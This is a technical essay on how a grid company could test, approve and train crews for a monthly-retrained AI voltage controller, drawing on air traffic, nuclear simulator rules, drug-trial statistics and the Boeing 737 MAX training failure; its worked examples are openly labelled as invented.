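Engineers keep a library of simulated scenarios and run every version of the controller through it. Each scenario has a fixed starting state and a fixed seed, the number that determines the simulator's random events, so any difference in results between versions comes from the controller. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane et al., 2026) describes an air traffic simulator that works this way. It generates scenarios from chosen traffic, weather and conflict patterns, and can reproduce each one from its seed. It also runs a single sector of airspace about 50 times faster than real time, whereas tests with a crew have to run in real time.

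For a grid controller, the comparison would have four steps:

1. Before seeing any results, the engineers fix the scenarios, the subgroups they will examine separately and the limits for each measure.
2. They start the validated baseline, the previous version and the new version from identical states, on a model of the grid as it is now.
3. They compare the first action each version takes. Later actions don't match up one by one, because a different first action leaves the grid in a different state.
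4. They let each run finish and record wrong actions, the number of switching operations, the time left at any handover, and the alarms.

The third step needs a tolerance so that a trivially different voltage setting doesn't count as a changed action. The table shows invented results for the voltage controller over 1,000 disturbances. The wrong actions match the earlier example, in which the January version failed during line outages and the July version on sunny middays.

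| Measure | January baseline | Version six |
|---|---|---|
| First actions that differ from the baseline | – | 96 (9.6%) |
| Wrong actions | 20 | 10 |
| Negative flips | – | 10, all on sunny middays |
| Switching operations per shift | 4 | 6 |
| Shortest time for the crew to take over | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Alarms per shift | 3 | 3 |

All ten wrong actions after retraining are new to the crew, but only the row for negative flips shows this. The total number of wrong actions fell by half, which looks like a clear improvement on its own.

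The comparison depends on the quality of the scenario library. According to Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, most methods for testing learned controllers search for the faults of one particular controller, and it is unclear how useful the resulting tests are for another. They instead run each candidate scenario through several controllers that behave differently. They favour scenarios that many controllers fail, but require at least one to pass, which proves that the scenario can be solved. They also sort scenarios by the behaviour these provoke, to avoid filling the library with near-copies. Across four simulated environments, the resulting libraries exposed more weaknesses than those chosen with a single controller.

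By July, the grid company would have six versions to use in choosing scenarios this way. Betten and colleagues discard any scenario that every controller fails, but the company should keep those scenarios for crew tests, because a crew may have to take over in exactly those situations.

### How strong should the evidence be?

A retrained model can score higher than the old one by luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested updates to classification models on data that had not been used to choose them. Of the updates accepted under a simple rule because their test score had risen, 12.5% to 25.6% were no better than the old model. That share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% when it was above two points. Under a stricter rule, updates were selected on one part of the data, tested on another, and accepted only if a cautious estimate of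 the gain exceeded a set minimum. This cut the overall share to 1.7% or less.

The wording of the rule also matters. A company could install an update unless the comparison shows clear harm, or only if it shows that any harm is within a set tolerance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both rules with 32 subgroups of 512 cases each, one of which had become worse by slightly more than the tolerance. The first rule allowed the harmful update in 99.7% of trials, and the second in 2.6%. Under the first rule, having less data makes an update more likely to be released, because harm is harder to prove.

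The second rule can require a great deal of data. Zhang and colleagues give a number of cases per subgroup that is enough to approve a safe update with probability at least 1 − β:

n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

α is the accepted risk of releasing a harmful update, K is the number of subgroups, and γ is the distance between the update's true performance and the limit. W is the range of possible differences between the two versions on one case, which is 2 if each scores either 0 or 1. Suppose the new version is exactly as good as the old one, the company tolerates a loss of two percentage points, and there are ten subgroups. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the formula gives about 69,000 scenarios per subgroup. The formula makes few assumptions, so more specialised tests can require fewer scenarios. But when Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public set of digits, it kept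 the old model in every run for lack of data, even when the update had improved average accuracy.

The company needs some test scenarios that its developers never see, and new ones after a version fails. Otherwise, engineers might adjust the failed version and retest it on the same scenarios. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, searching through 100 harmful candidates on the same data, without correcting for the number of attempts, led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time.

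The tolerance can differ between subgroups. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document-sorting system that retrains itself but blocks any new version that does worse on a list of critical categories. It allows average accuracy to vary otherwise. A grid company could treat high voltage during a line outage as critical and tolerate small losses elsewhere.

If a new version fails, Zhang and colleagues return to the old one. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans similarly recommends recording a failed modification and not installing it. On a changing grid, however, keeping the old version also requires evidence.

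### Examining air traffic AI like a trainee

Automatic measures miss some of what an experienced operator would notice. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents with exercises that NATS, a UK air traffic control company, uses to examine human trainees. The trainees take a five-month basic course whose content follows the UK regulator's requirements. The researchers recreated the course in a simulator, with about 30 practice exercises that developers could run at will and three examination exercises that were kept hidden from the developers.

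Each examination exercise lasted 30 minutes. An instructor watched the agent direct the traffic, graded it on a four-point scale and wrote a report justifying each grade. A certified assessor then considered the three reports together and judged the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The researchers left out communication and human factors, which the course also assesses.

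The agent Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while the agent Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient flight paths. In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas, and Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. The developers used the assessors' comments to revise Hawk's logic, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. The researchers retested Hawk in August and found it satisfactory in every area except safety.

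The safety grades show why the instructors were needed. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the permitted distance, so an automatic count would have found no violations. But the examiners require instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the weather changes, and Falcon's often did not ensure this. A voltage controller could likewise stay within its limits in every scenario by luck.

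The researchers tested how repeatable the grades were by having at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some performed by people and some by machines. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The instructors agreed about machines as consistently as they did about people. With this level of agreement, a broad improvement like Hawk's is believable, but a change of one grade by one instructor might be weak evidence about the agent.

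Carvell and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that experts can put successive versions of an AI through the same realistic examination and get comparable results. But engineers rewrote Hawk's rules by hand, so the study provides no evidence of how learned controllers change with retraining. The developers also received detailed comments on the first examination, which may have helped Hawk in the second if the exercises were the same. Most importantly, the instructors graded the agent's own work, and nobody tested whether a person could supervise it.

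A grid company could borrow the method as an inexpensive step before any crew test. Two experienced operators could watch replays of perhaps 20 scenarios where the new version differs most from the baseline and write down what they would have misunderstood.

### Choosing a response

Aviation already has a graded system for deciding how much training pilots need when an aircraft changes. The FAA's nonbinding guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), compares a "candidate" aircraft with a "base" aircraft that pilots already know and sorts the differences into five levels. At level A, pilots need only a bulletin or a revised manual page. Level B requires a lecture or computer-based lesson, level C requires practice on a device that reproduces particular systems, and level D requires practice in real time. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

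The level depends on tests with pilots as well as on engineering descriptions. In one test, pilots fly selected manoeuvres in the base aircraft and then, with no extra training, in the candidate. If they perform acceptably, the two handle alike enough for level B, C or D. In the next test, pilots take the proposed training, pass a check and then usually fly realistic trips. For some level A changes, the FAA also requires that safety not suffer if a pilot never reads the bulletin or forgets it.

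A grid company could use four responses instead of five levels, choosing among them by how the crew's task has changed and what would happen if the crew failed. The NRC's criteria for plant modifications already depend on changes in operators' tasks and the demands of those tasks. Higgins and colleagues separate these changes into new actions, modified actions and modified demands, such as less time to act. To estimate how much an action matters, they assume the crew fails to perform it and calculate how much the plant's risk rises. The same calculation would suit a retrained controller, because it doesn't require a guess about how well crews will cope with the new version.

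| Response | Measured change in the crew's task |
|---|---|
| Release with notice | Mistakes of familiar kinds in familiar situations, with similar warning time and workload |
| Difference training | Familiar kinds of mistake in new situations that operators can recognise, or a clear new warning sign |
| Partial crew test | A new kind of mistake, mistakes with no recognisable pattern, or a takeover time close to what crews need |
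| Full re-validation | A new role for the controller, or changes to several of the crew's tasks at once |

The company then adjusts its choice of row for the consequences of an error. If a missed mistake could disconnect customers or damage equipment, the company moves down one row. If a separately validated safety filter would stop the mistake in every case, it can move up one row.

In the table of invented results, version six makes a familiar kind of mistake in a new but recognisable situation. Crews need about four minutes to take over and have at least eight, so the measured change warrants difference training. But if a missed mistake could push the voltage high enough to trip equipment, the company should also run a partial crew test with sunny-midday scenarios. Such a test would probably have exposed the problem in the earlier example, where the crew caught only three of ten such mistakes.

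The company could check its own choices by adapting the FAA's test, which is done without extra training. A crew would run some scenarios with the baseline to establish how well the crew normally does, then similar ones with the new version and without any explanation. If the crew did equally well, a notice might be enough. Testing only two or three crews would give weak evidence, but it would quickly reveal a large problem.

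### Twelve small updates

Suppose the company calls for a response beyond a notice whenever an update changes more than 5% of first actions, and each monthly update changes 2%. Every update passes if the engineers compare it only with the one before. If the changes are independent and no update restores an old action, the share that differs from the baseline after n updates is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

After 12 updates this is about 21.5%, more than four times the limit, and the company has never triggered a response.

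The true share depends on which cases each update changes. It would be at most 2% if every update altered the same 2% of cases, and 24% if no two updates altered the same case. Updates can also reverse one another, which would lower the total. The company should therefore measure the difference from the baseline directly.

With the same independent changes, the third update would be the first to exceed a 5% limit against the baseline, at 5.9%. If the company then validated that version fully and made it the new baseline, it would need four full validations a year. With a 10% limit, the sixth update would be the first to exceed it, and the company would need two a year. Version six in July, five updates from the baseline, has changed 9.6% of its actions, so this measure would trigger a response under the 5% limit but not under the 10% limit.

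Accuracy can decline in the same way. Statisticians call this "bio-creep" in drug trials, where a series of drugs, each nearly as good as the last, can end with one that is clearly worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this decline for diagnostic software with a tolerance of five percentage points. Each update lost 2.5 points on one measure of accuracy and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so both were 1.25 points lower after every two updates. A policy that compared each version only with the last one approved allowed this decline.

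Comparing each new version only with the first also did badly. In a second simulation, the software improved for a while and then alternately worsened and recovered. A version could lose most of the gains and still look acceptable beside the original, so this policy did about as well as approving everything. The policies that worked better compared each new version with all the versions approved before it. Feng and colleagues assumed in both simulations that the patient population stayed the same, an assumption that fits a grid gaining batteries poorly.

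Engineers should compare a retrained controller's accuracy with that of every earlier approved version, rerun on the current grid. They should compare its behaviour with both the validated baseline, which crews used when they passed the test, and the previous version, which they have used most recently. If the January version is the validated baseline, for example, a return to it in July would show up only in the comparison with the previous version.

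Only a crew test should reset the baseline, because a notice or a lesson doesn't measure whether crews can supervise the new version. A partial test should reset it only for the tasks it covered. The company also shouldn't treat each version as a temporary risk just because it lasts only a month. Higgins and colleagues take duration into account for temporary plant changes, but 12 slightly riskier versions in a row add up to a year of extra risk.

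### Signs from the control room

Some problems will appear only in service. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes how a control room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, could watch for them. Software would log every operator command, compare it with the AI's advice and count manual interventions per shift. Operators would also rate their workload and their trust in the assistant. A grid company could collect much the same data, and four changes should prompt it to review a version it has already released.

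- **Overrides become more frequent.** Suppose crews usually override the controller six times a month. If overrides occur independently at a steady rate, a month with 12 or more would happen by chance about once in 50 months.
- **Takeovers come later.** If crews used to take over with six minutes left and now do so with three, the margin is shrinking even though every takeover succeeds.
- **A near miss occurs.** Wrong actions may happen only about once a month, too seldom for statistics, so the company should replay each near miss with both the baseline and the installed version.
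- **Conditions drift.** The grid may move outside the range that the scenario library covers, such as when midday demand falls below any value in it.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. It can fall because the controller has improved or because the crew has stopped checking. It can rise because a new version takes correct actions that look strange. Engineers can separate these cases by replaying the overridden actions in the simulator to see which were wrong. They should also replay a sample of the actions the crew let through.

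Drift can call for a new validation even without retraining. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), on automated inspection of medical devices, recommends clear triggers for revalidating unchanged models, because their inputs may change. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) applies the same principle to AI that designs drugs, and proposes monitoring human overrides and specifying in advance which changes require a reassessment, including any increase in the model's authority. For a grid, letting an unchanged controller act alone when it previously only gave advice would be such a change.

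A fixed calendar is a poor substitute for these triggers. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on risk models rather than controllers, updating only on a schedule risks doing too little when conditions change fast and wasting re-validation effort when they don't. A yearly crew test would still help catch gradual changes that no trigger detects.

### Controllers that learn while running

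The procedure assumes that someone can compare a new version before installing it. Online learning offers no point at which to do this, because the controller keeps changing in service. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, calls for particular care with online learning because learning from field data can improve performance while weakening limits that engineers have already validated.

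Engineers can recover part of what is missing by taking snapshots, which are copies of the controller made at regular intervals and run through the library with learning switched off. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) used a similar method to decide whether robots should adopt a new policy. The researchers made two identical copies of each robot's controller, gave the new policy to one and kept the old one in the other. They tested both with learning off, let both learn for 1,000 interactions on the same series of tasks, and tested them again. This distinguished a brief disruption from a loss that persisted after more learning. Grid engineers could use the second test to estimate how much a controller changes between snapshots.

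That estimate would set the interval between snapshots. If a controller changed 0.5% of its first actions each day, independently of earlier changes, it would exceed a 5% limit on the eleventh day. Weekly snapshots would catch this in time if the pace stayed steady, but a sudden change the day after a snapshot could go unnoticed for almost a week. Snapshots also give each state a version number, so engineers can restore it, use it to investigate an incident and load it into the training simulator.

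They don't give crews a fixed controller to learn. The company could provide one by letting a copy learn in the background and installing only snapshots that have passed the comparison. In practice, this would be scheduled retraining, and the company would give up immediate adaptation for a version it can test.

### Are the limits defensible?

No experiment shows that crews cope when 4% of a controller's actions change but fail when 6% do. The number of changed actions also doesn't measure the danger, since one change could be dangerous and a thousand could be harmless. Time limits have a firmer basis because a crew test measures how long a takeover takes. The percentage of changed actions is better treated as a reason to investigate, and it should never be the only reason to release a version.

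The company could check its limits by testing crews on a random sample of the updates that pass, even though the limits don't require it. If it sampled one in six, it would run about two of these tests a year. If crews struggled with one of these updates, the limits would be too loose. That is a slow way to gather evidence, so companies with similar controllers would learn much faster by pooling their results.

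Libraries also miss rare events. If a new version makes a disastrous mistake in one situation out of 10,000, a library of 5,000 randomly chosen scenarios has about a 61% chance of containing no example. Pepper and colleagues write that a comprehensive safety evaluation would include radio failures and aircraft straying into controlled airspace, but leave these to future work. Engineers are more likely to find such mistakes if they have software search for situations in which two versions act very differently, but the search won't find a failure that the simulator cannot represent.

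Strict limits can delay a repair. Suppose engineers discover the sunny-midday mistakes in July and correct them in version seven. If version seven exceeds the limit, it needs a crew test, which takes six weeks to arrange. Until that test is done, crews would keep supervising version six, whose mistakes they usually miss.

*Beyond survivorship bias* allows a reassessment to restrict or suspend a system's use as well as approve or withdraw it. The grid company could let version seven propose actions for an operator to approve, or switch version six off at midday and have the crew control the voltage by hand. If neither was practical, it could install version seven before the crew test, with a second operator watching it. It would then record why it judged delay to be the greater risk and set a date for the test.

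## How could simulators and crews keep up?

A company that retrains its controller every month has to keep both its simulator and its crews current. If the simulator still runs version six, testing a crew on it shows little about how they will work with version seven. Difference training, which covers only what has changed between two versions, helps only the crews that receive it before the next version arrives. Nuclear plants have detailed rules for keeping simulators and crews current, but their equipment changes far more slowly.

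### How closely must a simulator match the plant?

A US nuclear plant normally trains and examines its operators on a simulator that copies its own control room. Under 10 CFR 55.46, *Simulation facilities*, this simulator must respond as the plant would to operators' actions and to normal and accident conditions. The company that runs the plant must test the simulator throughout its life and correct the discrepancies it finds.

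The inspection procedure in NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities* requires the simulator to produce every alarm and automatic action that the plant would produce in the same circumstances, and no others. An AI controller's switching operations are automatic actions, so a simulator with an old version of the controller could fail this check even if its model of the plant were perfect.

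The regulation sets no deadline for copying a plant change into the simulator, but the industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, has set one. Nuclear News' *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-3.5-2009* (2010) explains that the 2009 edition allows 24 months after a change enters service, 12 to identify it and 12 to build it into the simulator. The standard's committee considered this "ample time". A simulator that took the full 24 months could be 24 versions behind a controller retrained monthly.

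ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), reaffirmed in 2024, has replaced the 2009 edition. According to the American Nuclear Society (2019), the 2018 edition requires a change control programme, which includes checks on each simulator change and a process for accepting differences from the plant. The NRC's guide has endorsed the 2009 edition since 2011, and the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) proposed in April to endorse the 2018 edition. Plants can be committed to different editions.

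For some newer reactor designs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires companies to correct simulator discrepancies "promptly" or justify leaving them. This rule would suit a retrained controller better than a fixed 24 months, because the company would have to consider each mismatch when it arose.

Nuclear simulators already keep up with scheduled changes to the reactor core. Roughly every 18 to 24 months, a reactor takes on fresh fuel and responds a little differently, though the operators' screens stay the same. If trainees use the simulator to gain the experience required for a licence, its models must match the most recent core. ANSI/ANS-3.5-2009 also requires a test of the simulated core every fuel cycle. A simulator for a controller retrained monthly would need the same updating and testing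 12 times a year.

### Running the real controller or imitating it

Engineers can put a controller into a simulator by writing a simpler program that behaves like it, or by running the real software on simulated readings. Imitation works well for a conventional controller because engineers know its rules. An imitation of a learned controller would have to reproduce its mistakes, because crews need practice with those most, but they are the part of its behaviour that engineers know least about. Engineers would also have to write a new imitation for every version.

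Running the real software in the simulator avoids this work. Refreshing the simulator to match the installed version might then take little more than copying a parameter file and checking the result.

Instructors stop, save and rewind simulations, but real software may not rewind with them. Nuclear News describes this problem with the digital chart recorders in many nuclear simulators. Because these recorders store their own history and cannot return to an earlier moment, a trainee might see one value on the recorder and another on the plant computer. ANSI/ANS-3.5-2009 lets a company keep such a device if it documents the noticeable differences and assesses whether they would affect training.

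This fault is more serious in a controller that uses past readings to decide what to do next. Suppose a crew takes over too late and the instructor rewinds ten minutes for a second attempt. The simulated grid returns to its earlier state, but the controller still holds the readings from the first attempt, in which the voltage rose. It might switch in a reactor at once, and the crew would face a different problem from the one it had just failed. Engineers would have to save and restore the controller's stored data together with the simulated grid.

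If the controller learns online, the simulator's copy should have learning switched off. Otherwise it would learn from a long series of staged emergencies, and the last crew would train with a different controller than the first crew did.

### Why simulated data can change a controller's behaviour

Even the real software may behave unrealistically in a simulator, because a neural network may have learned to use differences in the data that a person hardly notices. Measurements from a grid are noisy, some arrive late, and occasionally a sensor is dead. Simulated measurements are usually cleaner.

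In an invented example, voltage readings at one substation flicker slightly when many home batteries nearby are charging. The controller doesn't measure the batteries directly, and during training it came to rely on the flicker. The simulator's voltages don't flicker, so the controller acts in the simulator as if no batteries were charging. Crews would practise correcting mistakes that it doesn't make on the grid, and might never see its real ones.

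Engineers can check for this by feeding the controller measurements from a recorded disturbance, recreating that disturbance in the simulator, and comparing the controller's first actions in the two runs. The software and its settings are the same both times, so if the actions differ, the simulated readings are the likely cause. Adding realistic noise to the simulated readings might help, but engineers would have to repeat the comparison to confirm it.

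Nuclear plants do something similar when they compare the simulator with the plant after real events. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022), a draft guide, encourages companies to make this comparison within 120 days, which would be too slow for monthly updates.

### Grid and pipeline simulators

Grid companies' own training simulators typically connect a model of the grid to a copy of the control room software, so trainees see familiar displays and alarms. Pipeline simulators work much the same way, using a model of flow and pressure. Some companies instead train people on a generic system, which can teach general skills but not how a particular controller behaves.

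Unlike the nuclear rules, PER-005-2 and the pipeline rules don't require companies to test a simulator's accuracy throughout its life, and neither sets a deadline for updating one. If a pipeline company uses a tabletop exercise instead of a simulator, the crew learns how the controller behaves from the instructor's description, which may be several versions out of date.

A grid company could use a test from the NRC's 2022 draft to decide whether a mismatch between its simulator and its live controller matters. Under the draft, a company that trains operators for one plant on a simulator of another must show that the differences would not cause negative training. It does this by comparing the plants' design, procedures, control layout and "operational characteristics", among other things. If the simulator runs version five of the controller while the grid runs version six, only the operational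 characteristics differ. The grid company could train with version five for a few weeks if the comparison found no difference that affected a takeover. Otherwise, instructors could at least tell crews which of the simulated controller's behaviours no longer applied. The NRC's inspection procedure similarly calls for training on the plant's actual behaviour when a simulator fault could mislead operators.

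### Nuclear requalification

Licensed reactor operators return to training throughout their careers. The main rule, 10 CFR 55.59 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, requires continuous requalification programmes of up to 24 months each. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, showing in the latter that they can carry out a sample of the necessary actions. According to NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the operating test is given at least once every calendar year and the written examination at least once in each 24-month programme.

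The rule lists events that operators should practise, although a company can instead get approval for a training programme based on its own analysis of the operators' tasks. Under the list, operators practise some events, such as a loss of feedwater, every year and others every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear operators therefore already practise handling faulty automation, but too rarely for a controller retrained monthly.

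Operators must also be "cognizant of" changes to the plant's design and procedures. A bulletin could satisfy that requirement without giving anyone practice.

The written examination would be a poor way to check whether operators had adjusted to a new version, because an operator might know when version six tends to fail and still take over too late. The operating test is more useful because it measures what people do. It covers crews as well as individuals, and inspectors treat a failure rate above 20% as a performance deficiency. With six crews, two failures (33%) would exceed that threshold, but one (17%) would not.

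### Difference training and the Boeing 737 MAX

Nuclear crews requalify on a fixed schedule, whereas aviation bases extra training on what has changed. Manufacturers prepare tables to support the choice among the FAA's five training levels, listing each changed system and manoeuvre, its effect on handling and procedures, and the training it needs. A grid company could prepare a similar table for each controller release, with a row for every task in which the crew supervises the controller or takes over from it.

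The method depends on an accurate account of the change. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The FAA set the training for pilots of the previous model at level B, so they could qualify with a computer-based lesson and no simulator session. Neither the lesson nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS.

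The FAA made this decision partly because it misunderstood the software. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds. In a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about the extension. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

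Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a familiar stabiliser fault and correct it within seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. So pilots in the tests did not face the other alerts that the failure would set off.

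In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on each of two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model in the US for 20 months. Before letting it fly again, the FAA required new software that compared two sensors and could act only once for each event. It also required pilots to practice with MCAS and with false sensor readings as part of their training in a full flight simulator.

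Training was only part of the failure. One bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, which was dangerous whatever pilots knew about the software. MCAS was also conventional software, and its designers knew what they had changed. Engineers who retrain a neural network may not know what has changed, so they can give crews an equally incomplete description without deceiving anyone. That is another reason to base the level of training on side-by-side runs of the old and new versions. Crew tests should also start from the fault, such as a failed voltage sensor, so that operators face the accompanying alarms as well as the controller's wrong action.

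### Six crews and one simulator

Even a well-chosen lesson takes time to reach every crew. Nuclear plants usually repeat the same training sessions in successive weeks for different crews, according to the NRC's inspection procedure. The invented transmission company could do the same with six crews and one simulator. Crew A would train in week 1, crew B in week 2 and so on, until crew A returned in week 7.

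Suppose a new version enters service every four weeks. Version one starts in week 1, version two in week 5 and version three in week 9. Engineers need two weeks after each release to update the simulator, which runs the previous version until then. The table shows which version each crew last practised with at the end of week 12, when version three is about to leave service.

| Crew | Last week in the simulator | Version practised with | Version if the refresh were instant |
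|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Two | Two |
| B | 8 | Two | Two |
| C | 9 | Two | Three |
| D | 10 | Two | Three |
| E | 11 | Three | Three |
| F | 12 | Three | Three |

At the end of week 12, only crews E and F have practised with the version they supervise. When version four enters service the next morning, no crew has practised with it. Even if the simulator were refreshed instantly, only four crews would have practised with the version they supervise by the end of week 12, because only four can use the simulator in four weeks.

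For every crew to practise with a version before the next one replaces it, the release interval must be at least the refresh time plus one full rotation:

2 weeks + 6 weeks = 8 weeks

This standard is still weak, because the sixth crew would train in the version's last week of service. On average over the eight weeks, fewer than two of the six crews would have finished practicing with the installed version.

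The company would do better to train crews before installing the new version. It would refresh the simulator in weeks 1 and 2, train the crews in weeks 3 to 8 and install the version in week 9, so every crew would have practised with it before it went live. But the version's newest data would be eight weeks old by then. Crew A would also go back to supervising the old version for five weeks after practising with the new one, and would need a briefing on the day of the change. If engineers could prepare the next refresh while crews were training, the company could install a new version every six weeks, though each would still take eight weeks to reach the grid.

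Most of the delay comes from the rotation. If the company called in two crews a week for separate one-day sessions, it could train all six in three weeks. With the refresh cut to one week, a four-week interval would be barely possible, but would leave no time for illness, storms or a failed test.

The sessions also use simulator time. Suppose each crew gets two hours of difference training and then a short retest of four scenarios, each taking an hour and a half with preparation and discussion. That is eight hours per crew, or 48 hours per release for six crews. If all six crews train but only two take the retest, the total falls to 24 hours.

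| Release interval | Hours a year, all crews retested | Hours a year, two crews retested |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 624 | 312 |
| 8 weeks | 312 | 156 |
| 12 weeks | 208 | 104 |

A simulator available for 40 hours a week offers 2,080 hours a year, so retesting every crew every four weeks would take 30% of its time. The company could free those hours, but only by cutting practice for storms, blackouts and other emergencies unrelated to the controller.

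### Releasing fewer versions

The simplest remedy is to bundle updates. Engineers could keep retraining every month but install only every third version, which would leave enough time for a refresh, a full rotation and a repeat session for any crew that struggled. The controller would be less up to date, which matters on a grid that is changing quickly.

Bundling also makes each change larger, so crews would have more to learn at once, but the company would be more likely to notice that they had something to learn. The company would still need a faster route for urgent repairs.

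### Trial running

While crews train, the new version can run on live data, receiving the same measurements as the installed controller and recording the commands it would have sent, without sending them. This tests the version on real measurements, which the simulator cannot fully reproduce, and need not delay the release.

A trial run provides little evidence about what happens after the first action. If the new version would have switched in a reactor and the installed one did not, the real grid follows the installed version, and the two are no longer comparable. Rare mistakes are also easy to miss. If a version acts wrongly about once a month, like the invented July controller, a month's trial has a 37% chance of containing no wrong action.

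The company would also have to decide whether to show crews the trial version's proposals. Seeing them could help crews get used to the trial version before it took control, but crews would have two controllers to watch and might confuse what the active one was doing with what the trial one proposed.

### Sampling crews and keeping the old version

Testing a sample of crews saves time but can miss a problem. If two of the six crews would struggle with a new version, a random sample of two has a 40% chance of including neither. If three would struggle, the chance is still 20%. Sampling makes most sense as a check on whether the training worked after all six crews have had it, and it doesn't replace training for a crew that missed the session.

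A company that keeps the previous version ready can roll back to it if the new one causes trouble. In the schedule above, returning from version three to version two at the end of week 12 would leave four crews, rather than two, whose latest practice was on the installed version. But those crews would since have spent up to four weeks supervising version three. The simulator would also need a copy of the old version that instructors could load at short notice.

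Rollback also works only if the old version is still safe to use. If the grid has changed too much, or both versions share the same fault, the crew has to control the voltage by hand.

### Skills that do not depend on the version

Successful retraining can make that harder, because a controller that makes fewer mistakes gives its crew less practice at correcting them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors without it. In their example, moving from the least to the most informative checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails, because the organisation no longer pays for routine practice.

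These percentages are calculated, but Gan and Gan also review evidence from real work. In a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Other simulator research found that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is worrying for grid crews, because taking over from a controller mostly requires diagnosis and judgement.

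Training that starts after a failure comes too late to help with it. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each period, an organisation must start with 1.372 times the skill it needs, or it will fall short before the training helps.

They also find that people can make up for some lost skill by accepting more false alarms. In the worst case in their example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. A grid company could therefore tell crews to intervene at a lower level of suspicion for the first weeks after an update. The crews would interrupt more correct actions, which is acceptable only if brief manual control does little harm.

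Some regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice. To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. A similar rule for grid crews would not be enough, because an operator could work every required shift while the AI controller managed the voltage. Aviation has had a similar problem with manual flying. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but a 2016 government audit found that the agency was not well positioned to determine how often they did.

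The grid company should therefore switch the controller off for part of every crew's simulator week and measure how well the crew keeps the voltage within its band. For nuclear crews, the Code of Federal Regulations lists controlling the steam generators or feedwater by hand during start-up and shutdown among the events to practise each year. Manual practice stays valid when engineers retrain the controller, even if the simulator doesn't have the new software, but the simulator's model of the grid must still be current. This practice won't teach a crew to spot version six's mistakes, but it helps the crew recover from them.
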